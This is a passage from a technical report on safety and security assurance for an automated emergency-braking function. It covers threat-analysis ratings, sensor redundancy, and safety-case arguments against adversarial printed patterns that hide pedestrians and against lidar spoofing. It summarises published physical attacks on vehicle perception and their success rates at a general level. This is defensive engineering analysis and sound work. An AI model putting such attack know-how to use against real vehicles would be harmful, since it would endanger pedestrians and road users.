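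Pavlitska and colleagues come close to the proposed repair. They combine HARA and TARA in one workflow for learned perception in self-driving vehicles, and identify the integrity of sensor data, the neural network's behaviour and its outputs as relevant assets. One of their threat scenarios closely resembles attack A. A sticker on a vehicle makes the network output an empty road, so the car fails to detect a collision threat. They rate the risk as high, based on high impact and medium feasibility, since the attacker has to get physically close. Their suggested treatment includes adversarial training, in which the network is trained on inputs designed to cause errors. They acknowledge that the ratings are their own judgement, and they consider only cameras.

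For the braking function, the perceived scene would be much the same as the process model in STPA, and both attacks make it false. Their attack paths now start at the field of view, so the analysts have a reason to ask who could stand in it or shine a light into it. By asking this, they would also find attacks nobody had mentioned, such as blinding the camera. This improves the analysis with little effort and no change to the standard.

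The word "integrity" is still a problem. In TARA, data has integrity if it is complete and nobody has changed it by accident or without permission, and nobody changes the image in attack A. Pavlitska and colleagues describe a crafted object as adding malicious noise to the sensor data, but a camera that films a sticker accurately adds no noise. Their third asset, the network's outputs, suits the attack better.

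The integrity of the perceived scene must therefore mean that the scene matches the road. By this definition, the braking function loses integrity every day without any attacker, because no detector finds every pedestrian. As with the goals derived from STPA, the security team has to agree with the safety team on how many errors are acceptable, and under which attacks.

Unlike the other assets, the new one is only partly under the carmaker's control, because engineers can secure a gateway but not what people put beside a road. The standard allows requirements on the operational environment, though a useful one is hard to imagine here. *SoK* (Kühr, Hamad and colleagues, 2024) reviews 42 security papers on vehicle cameras and finds none devoted solely to defences in the physical world.

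### How feasible is an attack with light?

Once listed, the attacks still need a feasibility rating. The standard offers three example methods, and Breier and Hou show that two of them rate every attack path that requires physical access "very low", whatever the component's design.

The simplest method is based only on the attacker's position. Network access gives a high rating, adjacent medium, local low and physical very low. None of these categories describes a person at the roadside with a poster. For a severe impact, an analyst who chose "physical" because the attack takes place in the physical world would get a risk value of 2, while one who chose "adjacent" because the attacker only has to be near the car would get 4.

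The second method uses a formula from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, a general scale for software flaws:

E = 8.22 × V × C × P × U

V stands for the attacker's position, C for the complexity of the attack, P for the privileges it needs and U for whether a user has to act. For the easiest possible physical attack, E is 8.22 × 0.20 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85, or about 0.91, and anything up to 1.05 is rated "very low". A pattern that anybody could download and print would therefore get the lowest rating if the analyst classified the attack as physical. The standard's example for choosing an assurance level has the same bias, since a physical attack with severe impact gets CAL2, the lowest level for that impact.

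The third method adds up points for the effort an attack takes. A total of up to 13 means high feasibility, 14 to 19 medium, 20 to 24 low, and 25 or more very low. The scores for attacks A and B below are illustrative. Each attack has one column for the person who develops it and another for somebody who copies it after publication.

| Factor | Possible points | A: developer | A: copier | B: developer | B: copier |
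|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 0 (a day), 1 (a week), 4 (a month), 17 (six months), 19 (longer) | 17 | 0 | 17 | 1 |
| Expertise | 0 (layman), 3 (proficient), 6 (expert), 8 (several experts) | 6 | 0 | 6 | 3 |
| Knowledge of the item | 0 (public), 3 (restricted), 7 (confidential), 11 (strictly confidential) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Window of opportunity | 0 (unlimited), 1 (easy), 4 (moderate), 10 (difficult) | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
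| Equipment | 0 (standard), 4 (specialised), 7 (bespoke), 9 (several bespoke) | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Total | | 24 | 1 | 31 | 12 |
| Feasibility | | Low | High | Very low | High |
| Risk value, severe impact | | 3 | 5 | 2 | 5 |

Analysts using SAHARA also had to decide whether to rate the designer of a pattern or its user. Breier and Hou point out that smart card assessors solved this long ago by rating the two separately, as identification and exploitation, but ISO/SAE 21434 does not make the distinction. They also cite Schröder and Breier, who studied machine-learning models in automated driving and concluded that a single value cannot express the attacker's effort.

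The window of opportunity is just as hard to rate, because the scale allows only one score and the attacker has two kinds of access. An attacker can buy a lidar of the right type and practise on it for months, but has only a few seconds when the target car drives past. Breier and Hou give the first situation 0 points, while the second might deserve 4 or 10.

Kühr and colleagues had to change this method considerably to rate published attacks on vehicle cameras. (They report 35 attacks in the text but list 38 in the table.) They dropped elapsed time because most of the attacks exploit properties of the hardware, which made the factor meaningless. They replaced the window of opportunity with the distance at which the original researchers had tested the attack, rating distances up to 100 metres as unlimited and those below 10 centimetres as difficult.

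Six of the attacks they assign to the physical world use printed images, stickers or specially shaped objects, as attack A does. They rated four of these low risk and two medium. They gave the highest risk value to three attacks that aim projectors or lasers at objects in the scene. The printed attacks got low risk ratings partly because many of them require full knowledge of the target model, which adds 11 points to an attack's difficulty score. But only the person who designs the pattern needs that knowledge, so the low ratings may no longer hold once a pattern is published and others can use it.

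### Tests on production cars

Giving an attacker who copies a published pattern a score of 1 assumes that the pattern works on the car in question. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) gave some support for this assumption. It reported the first successful physical adversarial attack on a commercial classification system, using altered speed-limit signs that consistently fooled the system in real driving.

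Later tests were less favourable to the attacker. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tried three published methods on four 2023 and 2024 car models from leading brands in the United States. Each method uses stickers to hide a stop sign or a 25 mph speed-limit sign from the car's camera. They did not know how the cars' recognition systems worked, so they designed the stickers against two publicly available detectors and hoped the stickers would also work on the cars. They drove towards the sign at 5 mph from about 50 metres away, in bright afternoon sun on the roof of a car park, and repeated every test three times.

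Of the 30 combinations of car, sign, method and detector, 28 failed every time and two succeeded every time, both against the same car's stop-sign recognition. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% when the original studies tested their stickers on models the stickers weren't designed for. One method that had reached 89.8% in its original study, and had reportedly worked on a commercial car, never succeeded. Poor copies are unlikely to explain the failures, since the team's versions did about as well as the originals, or better, under the original conditions.

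Wang and colleagues attribute part of the difference to memory. They showed each car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars had kept the sign in memory. To hide a sign from such a car, the stickers have to work at every moment when the camera might recognise it. An attack that fools the detector in half of the frames is 50% successful under the usual measure, but the car may still register the sign on every pass. Memory cannot be the whole explanation, because the one car that did not keep signs in memory also resisted every attack, and the one car that the stickers fooled did keep them.

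It is uncertain how much of this protection would extend to emergency braking. A car can safely remember a stop sign's position for a minute, but a pedestrian may have moved by then. Ordinary object tracking keeps a detection for at most about three seconds, according to Wang and colleagues. A car at 60 km/h travels 50 metres in that time, so attack A could still fail if the detector marked the pedestrian even once over that distance. Remembering obstacles for longer would make a braking function harder to deceive with attack A but easier to deceive with attack B, because an attack that makes something appear would then need to succeed only once.

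The tests suggest that a copier using a pattern designed for another detector will usually fail, and that the developer's column is often the more realistic rating for attack A. But an average over several models is poor evidence about any one of them. The other three cars' results do not protect the owner of the car with the vulnerable stop-sign function, and an attacker who does not care which car is affected needs only one vulnerable model. A carmaker therefore has to test its own car, including the lidar, since traffic-sign tests provide no evidence about attack B.

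### Proposals for changing the risk value

The five factors measure how much effort an attack takes, not whether the car would notice it. Mairaj ud din and Ahmed (2026), in *Model-Free Stealthy Attack on Vehicle Systems and Its Implications for ISO/SAE 21434*, propose to include this. One of the standard's example formulas is R = 1 + I × F, where I is a number for the impact and F one for the feasibility. They add a factor E for evasion:

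R = 1 + I × F × E

E is the share of attacked samples that the car's best monitor fails to flag. For a severe impact and high feasibility, I × F is 4. If the detector reports an empty road under attack A, nothing in the car flags the attack, so E is 1 and the risk value stays at 5. If a plausibility check flagged 60% of the false measurements in attack B, E would be 0.4 and the risk value 2.6.

The proposal rewards carmakers for measuring detection instead of assuming it, but it treats detecting an attack as equivalent to stopping it. In the proposal's simulation of false data on a car's internal network, a denial-of-service attack pushed the car out of its lane for about a second. The formula lowers that attack's risk from 5 to 1 because one monitor always detected it. Ghost braking can cause a crash just as quickly, so for attack B, E should count only alarms that come early enough to prevent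 the braking.

Breier and Hou propose another rule, developed for attacks on chips, that could also apply to perception. Analysts give a component no credit for resisting an attack until they have the required evidence. For attack A, they would have to use the copier's score of 1 until tests on the actual detector justified a higher one. This is a strict requirement, because they would have to repeat the tests after every change to the detector.

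Official revisions have addressed other problems. A supplement to Regulation 155, in force since January 2024, improved the explanations and examples for spoofing threats (GlobalAutoRegs, 2023), but entry 4.1 still concerns messages. In April 2026 the United Kingdom proposed further changes to the threat list to cover operator risks. GlobalAutoRegs's summary of that proposal includes threats involving messages, code and unauthorised access, but none involving what a car's sensors perceive. The second edition of ISO/SAE 21434 would be the natural place for a clearer rule, but Krzeszewski estimates that it is still years away. In the meantime, a carmaker can include the sensors' fields of view in the item definition, since the first edition already lets each company decide where the item's interfaces are.

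## Redundant sensors and the assumption of independent failure

A carmaker cannot stop people from printing patterns or aiming lasers to deceive a sensor, but it can fit a second sensor in the hope that an attacker will not deceive both at once. Safety engineers wanted two sensors long before attacks were a concern, partly because a second sensor could reduce the testing needed. As a rule of thumb, if a sensor passes n tests without a miss, engineers can be about 95% confident that its miss rate is below 3/n. To show that a car misses at most one pedestrian in a million, they would therefore need about three million encounters without a miss. If a camera and a lidar fail independently, they can reach the same rate when each misses at most one pedestrian in 1,000, which takes only about 3,000 encounters to show.

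If either sensor can trigger braking, engineers can multiply the two rates to get the one in a million. In the braking case, this reasoning would sit under Goal 2, which covers the missed pedestrian:

- Strategy for Goal 2: argue over the camera and the lidar, either of which can trigger braking.
- Goal N1: The camera and its detector miss at most one pedestrian in 1,000.
- Goal N2: The lidar misses at most one pedestrian in 1,000.
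- Assumption of the strategy: The two sensors miss pedestrians independently of each other.

The tests support N1 and N2, but the remaining factor of 1,000 rests only on the assumption that the sensors fail independently. An engineer can make this assumption without writing it down, by multiplying the probabilities of the two branches under an AND gate in a fault tree.

### Common causes

In a common-cause failure, a single event or weakness makes several components fail together. Fog or a fault in a shared power supply can impair a camera and a lidar at the same time. The usual defence is diversity, which means using components that work in different ways. Bloomfield and colleagues give the North American blackout of 2003 as an example of a lack of diversity, since the backup systems were too similar to the primary ones and failed in the same way.

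Diverse components still fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent. In the experiments that Bloomfield and colleagues review, several teams wrote programs for the same task. Adding a second, different program typically made failure 10 to 100 times rarer. If two programs each failed once in 1,000 runs and their failures were independent, adding the second would make failure 1,000 times rarer. One explanation is that some inputs are hard for everybody, so separate teams make similar mistakes. A camera and a lidar probably have less in common than two such programs, but a small pedestrian in dark clothing may be hard for both to detect.

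Engineers often allow for this with a "beta factor", the share of a component's failures that also affect its partner. They estimate it from failure records or from a checklist about shared parts and physical separation. With a beta factor of 5%, the joint miss rate of the two sensors is:

0.05 × 0.001 + (0.95 × 0.001)² ≈ 5.1 in 100,000

ISO 26262 also calls for an analysis of dependent failures, in which engineers look for shared causes and for faults that spread from one part to another.

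### Adding an attacker

Suppose now that the sensors really are independent in ordinary driving, but that attackers interfere with a share a of all encounters and defeat both sensors in a share s of those. The joint miss rate is then approximately:

(1 − a) × (camera miss rate × lidar miss rate) + a × s

If attackers interfere with one encounter in 10,000 and succeed half the time, the result is again about 5.1 in 100,000, or 51 times the rate without attacks. All these inputs are illustrative, and one attack in 10,000 encounters is surely too many for most cars. Changing one input at a time shows which of them matter:

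| Inputs | Joint misses per million encounters |
|---|---|
| No attacks | 1 |
| One encounter in 10,000 attacked, half of the attacks succeed | 51 |
| The same, but each sensor misses only one pedestrian in 10,000 | 50 |
| The same as the second row, but attacks are ten times rarer | 6 |
| The same as the second row, but only 5% of attacks succeed | 6 |
| One encounter in a million attacked, half of the attacks succeed | 1.5 |

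The product a × s accounts for most of the probability of a miss unless attacks are very rare. Making both sensors ten times more reliable could take years of work and would prevent one miss in 51.

Engineers can estimate *s* by testing, at least for the attacks they know about. They cannot measure *a* on a test track because it depends on what other people decide to do, and it could rise sharply within days of somebody publishing an attack method. *a* is also an average over a whole fleet, but at a crossing where an attacker is waiting, its value is close to 1.

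A larger beta factor is a poor way to account for attacks, even though 5% happened to give the same total as the attacks. Beta is a share of ordinary failures, so using it this way would make a more reliable sensor also appear to suffer fewer successful attacks.

### One object against two sensors

A single object can deceive both sensors, so s may be larger than the tiny value it would have if deceiving them took two separate attacks that rarely coincided. In *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021) altered the shapes of ordinary objects, such as a traffic cone, so that neither a camera's detector nor a lidar's would register them. They attacked two open-source driving systems, Baidu Apollo and Autoware, whose designs they knew in full.

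The altered objects escaped detection in more than 91% of cases when the researchers inserted them into 100 recorded driving scenes. In a simulator, a car driven by Apollo at 30 km/h hit the altered cone in all 100 runs and stopped for an ordinary cone every time. Both sensors' detectors missed the altered cone in every frame, so no rule for combining their results could have prevented the collisions. The best defence the researchers tried still let 66% of attacks succeed.

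The physical evidence is more limited. A lidar on a real vehicle detected a printed, altered cube in only one of 108 frames, but that test had no camera. When a camera and lidar were tested together, they missed a cone at 18 of 20 positions, but the cone was less than a sixth of full size. These objects are made to go undetected themselves, whereas the pattern in attack A hides a person, so the result applies most directly to a car that must brake for things left on the road.

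In 2024 Zhu and colleagues used an object that interfered with camera, lidar and radar together. Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026), in *SoK: The Next Frontier in AV Security*, reviewed 48 studies of attacks on vehicle perception and found only seven that targeted systems with several sensors. Sixteen of the 48 propose combining sensors as a defence, often without evidence that this would stop the attack they studied.

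### What happens when software merges the data

Cao and colleagues tested systems in which each sensor has its own detector and fixed rules combine the results. Many newer systems use learned fusion, in which one neural network merges the data before it detects anything. Cui, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *AdvMTO*, tested two fusion detectors of this kind and a third detector that uses only cameras. They inserted an altered traffic cone into recorded drives and counted a success when the detector's confidence in the cone fell below 0.3. They compared their own method with their version of the 2021 one:

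| Detector | Sensors | 2021 method | New method |
|---|---|---|---|
| BEVFusion | Camera and lidar | 3% | 81% |
| DeepInteraction | Camera and lidar | 73% | 100% |
| BEVFormer | Cameras only | 42% | 85% |

An engineer who tested BEVFusion only with the older method might have concluded that learned fusion solved the problem. The new results come from digital tests by researchers who had full knowledge of each detector, and nobody has yet built a physical version of the cone.

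Cui and colleagues also changed the data from one sensor at a time. With DeepInteraction, changing only the camera images cut the average confidence from 0.54 to 0.05, although the lidar data still showed an ordinary cone. The lidar therefore provided almost no backup. A fault tree with separate branches for camera and lidar would be wrong for this detector, because a false image can make the whole network fail.

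Radar can be just as weak a backup. Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving*, disturbed one sensor at a time in five fusion models. In one object detector, strong motion blur in the front camera's images lowered average precision by a quarter, while removing 70% of the radar points lowered it by 3%. Losing radar points had so little effect because such models commonly propose objects from the image first and keep only the radar points that match. Radar therefore has little chance to restore a pedestrian who is missing from the image. Zhou and colleagues recommend checking the sensors against each other, but they did not test such checks.

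An attacker can also fool a consistency check. The survey *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) reports that in 2022 Hallyburton and colleagues spoofed only the lidar and defeated all eight perception algorithms they tested, some of which also used a camera. The attack works because a single camera measures direction much better than distance, so false lidar points in line with a real car can agree with the image even though they put the car at the wrong distance. Attack B might therefore succeed against the braking function even if both sensors must agree, provided that the camera detects a real vehicle further ahead.

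Khan and Hasan (2026), in *Cross-Modal Phantom*, went further and falsified both sensors' data. They added a matching image and cluster of lidar points to 400 recorded scenes, and the detector accepted the false car or pedestrian in 85.5% of them. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the false data imitated real cars and pedestrians so closely that the experiment came close to testing whether a detector recognises a pedestrian when it receives a pedestrian's data. Khan and Hasan also did not test false lidar points alone, which might have done nearly as well. The study still illustrates why agreement between sensors is poor proof that an object exists once an attacker can control both.

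### When a second sensor still helps

Diverse sensors are harder to attack even where their failures are not independent. A printed pattern changes an object's colours but not its shape, so it barely affects a lidar, and false laser pulses do not add a pedestrian to the camera image. To deceive both sensors, an attacker needs either a specially shaped object or two coordinated attacks. Khan and Hasan point out that two false signals would have to arrive within tens of milliseconds of each other and stay aligned while the car moves. A safety case should give credit for these difficulties by reducing s in the calculation above.

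Checks over time can help too, because an attack may work only at certain distances. Against BEVFormer, one version of the altered cone reduced the average confidence to 0.07 at 6.5 metres, but confidence at 10 metres was 0.60, well above the threshold. A car that stored the earlier detection would have some warning, though at 60 km/h it needs about 17 metres to stop even under hard braking. Attacks don't always weaken with distance, and the version for BEVFusion worked better at 10 metres than at 5.

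In another test, past frames gave BEVFormer some protection. When Cui and colleagues used an ordinary cone in the earlier frames and the altered one only in the latest, 29% of attacks failed. The figure was 14% when the cone was altered in every frame, as would normally happen with a real object.

Each extra sensor also gives attackers another target. BSI advises engineers to count this larger attack surface when they calculate the safety gain from redundancy, and warns that little or no gain may remain. Attack B, for example, cannot stop a car that has no lidar. If the carmaker adds a lidar and lets either sensor trigger braking, the car will miss fewer pedestrians, but attackers will have a new way to cause ghost braking.

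### Rewriting the independence claim

Bloomfield and colleagues recommend that engineers not assume independence and that they base their estimates of joint failure on experiments where possible. They also suggest putting sensors from different manufacturers on separate channels. In the braking case, engineers could replace the independence assumption with three goals and a narrower assumption:

- Goal N3: In ordinary driving, both sensors miss the same pedestrian in at most five encounters per million.
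- Solution for N3: 600,000 encounters recorded with both sensors, including fog and low sun, without a joint miss.
- Goal N4: Either sensor can trigger braking while the other's data is false.
- Solution for N4: tests that combine false data from one sensor with genuine data from the other.
- Goal N5: The attackers described in the context make both sensors miss a pedestrian in at most half of their attempts.
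- Solution for N5: trials by testers who know the design and may use any object or light source that those attackers could obtain.
- Assumption: Attackers interfere with at most one encounter in 100,000.

These numbers are again illustrative. If Goal 2 allows ten joint misses per million encounters, N3 uses up five and leaves five for attacks. If half of all attacks succeed, that permits ten attacks per million encounters, or one in 100,000. Nobody can prove that attacks will stay below this limit, but a reviewer can judge whether that is plausible.

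The engineers would have to repeat the tests whenever they retrain the detector, even if its average performance improves. Bloomfield and colleagues retrained a network that sorts internet traffic into harmless sessions and attacks. Its accuracy rose from 97.7% to 99%, but it misclassified 784 test items, out of 170,603, that it had classified correctly before. They warn that retraining could similarly stop a vehicle's detector from compensating for a weakness of the lidar. Retraining the detector to resist attack A might therefore create new joint misses in ordinary driving.

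## Sensor spoofing and adversarial inputs in a safety argument

The goals for redundant sensors describe the object detector only by its miss rate. A carmaker also has to explain how errors in single images affect the risk to a pedestrian in the road. Safety engineers have argument patterns for learned components that make this connection, but these patterns barely cover attackers.

### From the detector to the hazard

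The University of York published a widely used set of patterns, *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021). AMLAS divides the argument for a learned component into six stages: scope, requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. Borg and colleagues followed these stages for SMIRK's pedestrian detector.

The argument starts from a safety requirement for the detector, which comes from hazard analysis of the whole vehicle. For example, the detector may have to identify pedestrians at a crossing when the car is 50 metres away. Engineers turn this into requirements they can test, such as an accuracy of at least 0.93 for people in a defined area, in any pose and across a stated range of light. The top claim is that the detector meets its safety requirements. The correctness of those requirements is an assumption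 that the vehicle's own safety case has to support. If the vehicle's analysts overlooked attacks, the argument for the detector can be complete without addressing them.

AMLAS mentions attackers only in its last stage, where adversarial behaviour is one of several possible causes of erroneous inputs. Engineers log the errors they expect, then argue that the system monitors for them and responds acceptably. Attack A fits this poorly, because the input is an accurate image and a monitor would have to catch an error that the detector missed. To make up for errors in single images, one suggested remedy is for the system to accept a pedestrian only if the detector marks one in most of a series of images. This could help the attacker, because a pattern that works in 60% of images could hide the pedestrian from the system altogether, although the detector was right in the other 40%.

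The advice on verification suits attacks much better. The people who verify the model should try to break it and keep their test data from the developers, who could otherwise fix the specific failures without fixing the general weakness. The same rule makes sense for printed adversarial patterns.

An accuracy of 0.93 doesn't tell anyone how often the car will hit something. Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021), in *The missing link*, connect the two with a calculation. For each dangerous situation, in simplified form:

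P(crash) = P(situation) × P(errors | situation) × P(crash | situation and errors)

"Errors" here means a sequence of errors long enough to be dangerous. In the worked example, an automated car approaches a stopped car at up to 40 km/h, using a learned lidar detector that processes ten frames a second. Analysis and simulation showed that braking has to lapse for about half a second, or five frames, to cause a crash. The car's tracking software keeps an object through eight missed frames and drops it at the ninth. The researchers therefore counted 14 misses as dangerous, in an approach of at most 55 frames.

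The detector missed the car ahead in about 5% of test frames. To allow for sampling error, the researchers used miss rates of 6.7% for ordinary scenes and 11% for crowded ones. If misses are independent from frame to frame, the chance of 14 or more in one approach is about 1 in 87,000 in ordinary scenes and 1 in 485 in crowded ones, or 1 in 10,000 overall. With one such approach every 500 metres, this would still mean a crash every 5,000 kilometres, under the researchers' cautious assumption that 14 misses always cause a crash.

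Salay and colleagues point out that the independence assumption fails for unusual-looking cars. A detector that misses such a car once will probably keep missing it. They do not discuss attacks, but a pedestrian beside an adversarial pattern is an extreme case of the same problem. If the pattern works throughout the approach, the middle term of the formula is close to 1 and the reassuring figure no longer holds. If the pattern instead made the detector miss the pedestrian in half of the frames at random, at least 14 misses in total would be almost certain, but 14 in a row would occur in only about one in 760 approaches. Testers of attack A should therefore report the longest run of misses as well as the average miss rate.

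Two publications from 2026 add less to the link between component and hazard. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 112 studies but excludes security papers not framed as AI or safety assurance. The review includes adversarial testing as one type of evidence, but no argument about who the attacker is. The worked case is an AI system that helps to evaluate government tenders, so it contains no vehicle hazards. Two of the four patterns are still useful here, one for hazards that developers discover only after training and the other for systems that keep changing.

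Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems*, consider vision-language-action models, which drive from camera images and follow a user's instructions. They extend HARA by combining instructions with nine driving situations, such as overtaking and reversing. They provide two patterns, one for arguing that the car rejects dangerous instructions and one for arguing that it accepts safe ones. Their case study, SimLingo, drives in a simulator with a camera as its sensor. Its safety case includes a goal that the system processes camera information properly, which attack A would defeat, but neither pattern helps engineers support that goal. Yu and colleagues leave adversarial instructions and inconsistent perception to future work.

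### The complete argument

The argument below continues the revised braking case and uses its numbering. The braking goals come from the unsafe control actions in STPA, and each attack is a defeater of one of these goals. The braking logic balances missed pedestrians against false stops. The car brakes hard as soon as the detector marks a pedestrian in its path. If only the lidar reports an obstacle, the car brakes gently for one second, then hard if the obstacle is still there. From 60 km/h, it stops in about 29 metres. The numerical limits are illustrative.

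"Fits" means a node from the existing patterns works as it stands and engineers know how to support it. "Reword" means the node works once its wording is changed. "Unsupported" means nobody can currently supply adequate evidence for it.

| Node | Content | Support | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal 1 | The braking function is acceptably safe on urban roads at up to 60 km/h. | Goals 2 to 6 | Fits |
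| Context: attackers | One person at the roadside who knows the design and has printed material or commercially available laser equipment | Threat analysis | Reword |
| Context: correct perception | What the sensors and detector should report in every situation on the road | None | Unsupported |
| Assumption: frequency | Attackers interfere with at most one encounter in 100,000. | None | Unsupported |
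| Strategy | Argue over each hazard, covering accidental and deliberate causes | Hazard analysis | Fits |
| Goal 2 | The risk from failing to brake for a pedestrian is acceptably low. | Goal 2.1 | Fits |
| Goal 2.1 | The controller requests braking for a pedestrian in the car's path in all but {limit} of encounters. | Goals 2.1.1 and 2.1.2 | Reword |
| Goal 2.1.1 | Low sun and other ordinary conditions rarely hide a pedestrian. | Detector tests and the linking calculation | Fits |
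| Goal 2.1.2 | Printed patterns do not prevent the car from braking in time (attack A). | Goal 2.1.2a, or Goals 2.1.2b and 2.1.2c together | Reword |
| Goal 2.1.2a | No printed pattern of up to one square metre hides a pedestrian from the detector. | Tests with known patterns | Unsupported |
| Goal 2.1.2b | The lidar reports the pedestrian at least 35 metres away, whatever is printed nearby. | Track tests with dummies and patterned boards | Fits |
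| Goal 2.1.2c | The car brakes for an obstacle that only the lidar reports. | Tests with genuine lidar data and no detections | Fits |
| Goal 3 | The risk from braking without cause is acceptably low. | Goal 3.1 | Fits |
| Goal 3.1 | The controller requests hard braking on a clear road at most {limit} times per million kilometres. | Goals 3.1.1 and 3.1.2 | Reword |
| Goal 3.1.1 | Stray reflections rarely lead to hard braking. | Road trials | Fits |
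| Goal 3.1.2 | False laser pulses do not lead to hard braking (attack B). | Goals 3.1.2a to 3.1.2c | Fits |
| Goal 3.1.2a | The car does not brake hard for a lidar-only obstacle that lasts less than one second. | Tests with recorded and altered lidar data | Fits |
| Goal 3.1.2b | The attackers described cannot keep a false obstacle in a moving car's lidar data for a full second. | Spoofing trials | Reword |
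| Goal 3.1.2c | One second of gentle braking does not endanger following traffic. | Track tests and simulation | Fits |
| Goal 4 | The analyses identified all credible hazards and causes, including attacks through light. | STPA scenarios, threat analysis and an independent search | Reword |
| Goal 5 | The function stays acceptably safe as attacks and software change. | Yearly review, and new tests after each retraining or published attack | Reword |
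| Goal 6 | The evidence is genuine and applies to the cars on sale. | Supplier audits and signed records | Fits |

Twelve of the 22 nodes fit as written, seven need new wording and three lack adequate support. Most of the rewording replaces an absolute claim with a limit, or describes where an attacker can stand instead of their network access. Goal 3.1.2b was originally worded as a claim that an attack path has low feasibility, but now uses a time in seconds, which is easier to test than a rating.

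A carmaker that passes the spoofing trials for Goal 3.1.2 has direct evidence that its car withstands attack B. For attack A, Goal 2.1.2a is unsupported, so the argument relies on the lidar instead and does not include the claim that the detector resists printed patterns. For a car that relies on a camera alone, as SimLingo does, Goals 2.1.2b and 2.1.2c would be unavailable and the argument against attack A would fail.

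Even with a lidar, the argument for Goal 2.1.2 covers only printed patterns. Attacks that deceive both sensors fall under the separate goal about joint misses and need their own trials.

### Why false pulses are easier to argue about

To make a lidar report a false obstacle, an attacker has to get light to the sensor from the direction it is measuring, at a wavelength it accepts, and while it is detecting reflections. A lidar with a range of 100 metres needs to detect reflections for only about 0.7 microseconds after each pulse. The attacker also has to keep this up while the car travels at almost 17 metres per second. Engineers can write these physical limits into a claim and check them with instruments.

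The braking logic also reduces the false signal to a few quantities, such as the obstacle's size, distance and duration. An attacker may send pulses in many ways, but Goal 3.1.2b holds if none of them produces a false obstacle that lasts a full second. The goal still holds after the carmaker retrains the camera's detector, because the lidar hasn't changed. It can fail if attackers get better equipment or the supplier alters the lidar, and engineers can watch for both.

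The corresponding limits for a printed pattern are much less useful. Engineers can restrict Goal 2.1.2a to patterns of a certain size, but a colour print that covers 100 by 100 pixels in the image can still take about 10^72,000 different forms. No known measurement of the print separates the harmful forms from the harmless ones, so testers have to show each pattern to the detector. A long search that finds no harmful pattern does not prove that none exists, and retraining the detector may change which patterns are harmful.

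Mathematical proof doesn't close this gap at present. Some methods prove that a detector's output stays the same if no pixel in a given image changes by more than a small amount. Hawkins and colleagues comment that knowing a network tolerates changes below 0.06 in one image does little to help a user predict how it will behave in rain. Such a proof is also of little help against attack A, because a printed pattern changes a small part of the image by a large amount. Bloomfield and colleagues conclude that this kind of proof provides no evidence that a whole system is robust. They add that some vision models may be impossible to verify against the properties that matter for a vehicle's safety.

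Engineers can still make a narrower claim about the detector, such as "Four testers who knew the model spent 20 days searching and found no pattern of up to one square metre that hid a pedestrian for more than half a second." A reviewer can judge whether that effort was enough, but the claim would not justify removing the lidar.

The contrast between attacks A and B depends on the example car using its lidar in a simple way. A learned lidar detector, like the one Salay and colleagues studied, could have its own adversarial inputs. A carmaker that added such a detector to the braking function would have to reconsider Goal 2.1.2b and might find attack B as hard to argue about as attack A.

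### Defining correct perception

Without a definition of correct perception, engineers can count errors only in labelled images. Hawkins and colleagues describe a "semantic gap" between what people intend a learned component to do and what its written requirements cover. They consider a complete set of requirements for an open road very hard to write. For example, the requirements would have to specify whether a person on a poster counts as a pedestrian, and whether someone almost hidden behind a large picture of a car does.

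A perception contract is the best available substitute. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety (2026)* points out that common detectors have no error specification, and corrects what a car's controller receives by using contracts that bound perception errors. For the braking function, a contract might require that the process model contains an obstacle within two metres of the pedestrian's true distance, with no gap longer than half a second. Such a contract describes the errors the braking logic can tolerate, which is much easier than describing everything the detector should recognise.

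But the contract doesn't show that the detector satisfies it. Tests on ordinary roads can provide evidence that it does under ordinary errors, but a printed pattern might still make the detector violate the contract. Someone also has to decide which objects count as pedestrians.

### How often attacks happen

Nobody can defend the assumption that attackers interfere with at most one encounter in 100,000. Engineers could include attacks in the linking calculation by treating the presence of an adversarial pattern as another condition, like a crowded scene, but they would still need the probability that a pattern is present, which is the figure they lack.

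The most practical repair is to work out how many attacks would change the decision. Suppose the function prevents 200 serious injuries a year across a fleet. With the illustrative rates for the medium lidar threshold (70% of attempts at attack B succeed and 2% of false stops seriously injure someone), attackers would have to make about 14,000 attempts a year to cancel out the benefit. If they choose their moment and 20% of false stops cause serious injury, about 1,400 attempts would be enough. A reviewer can consider whether these numbers are plausible without estimating the true number of attempts.

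A pattern from Lee and colleagues compares a system's risk with that of an accepted alternative, here a car without automatic braking. Attack A at worst removes the protection of automatic braking, so the pedestrian is no worse off than in front of that car, unless the driver has come to rely on the function. Attack B causes a stop that would not otherwise have happened, so its frequency matters more.

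This comparison can show that the function does more good than harm overall, but it cannot show that the remaining risk is fair to the people injured by false stops.

### Attacks that leave no trace in the car

After attack A, the car's log may show nothing unusual, and the attacker can remove the print before anyone investigates. After attack B, the log may show an obstacle that looks like any other.

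Monitors for unusual conditions offer limited help against adversarial inputs. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025), in *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, calculate a running level of confidence in a self-parking car's object detector by combining uncertainty about the model and its data with conditions such as fog, rain, light, road surface and speed. On a bright, dry day, this method could report high confidence while a printed pattern was hiding a person from the detector. SMIRK instead checks for inputs unlike its training data. This check might detect a strange pattern, but an attacker who knows about it could look for a pattern that fools both the detector and the check.

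A better repair is to save a few seconds of raw camera and lidar data whenever the sensors disagree about a person-sized obstacle, and after every emergency stop. Investigators could then look at the scene or run a newer detector on the data. The data would also help to estimate how often attacks happen. Such monitoring is still rare in safety cases. Lee and colleagues found that at most 10% of the studies they reviewed connect claims to monitoring in operation.

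The recordings would miss an attack that deceived both sensors, because the sensors' outputs would still agree. The recordings also raise privacy questions, since most would show ordinary people in the street. They help protect later road users, but not the person the car has just failed to detect.

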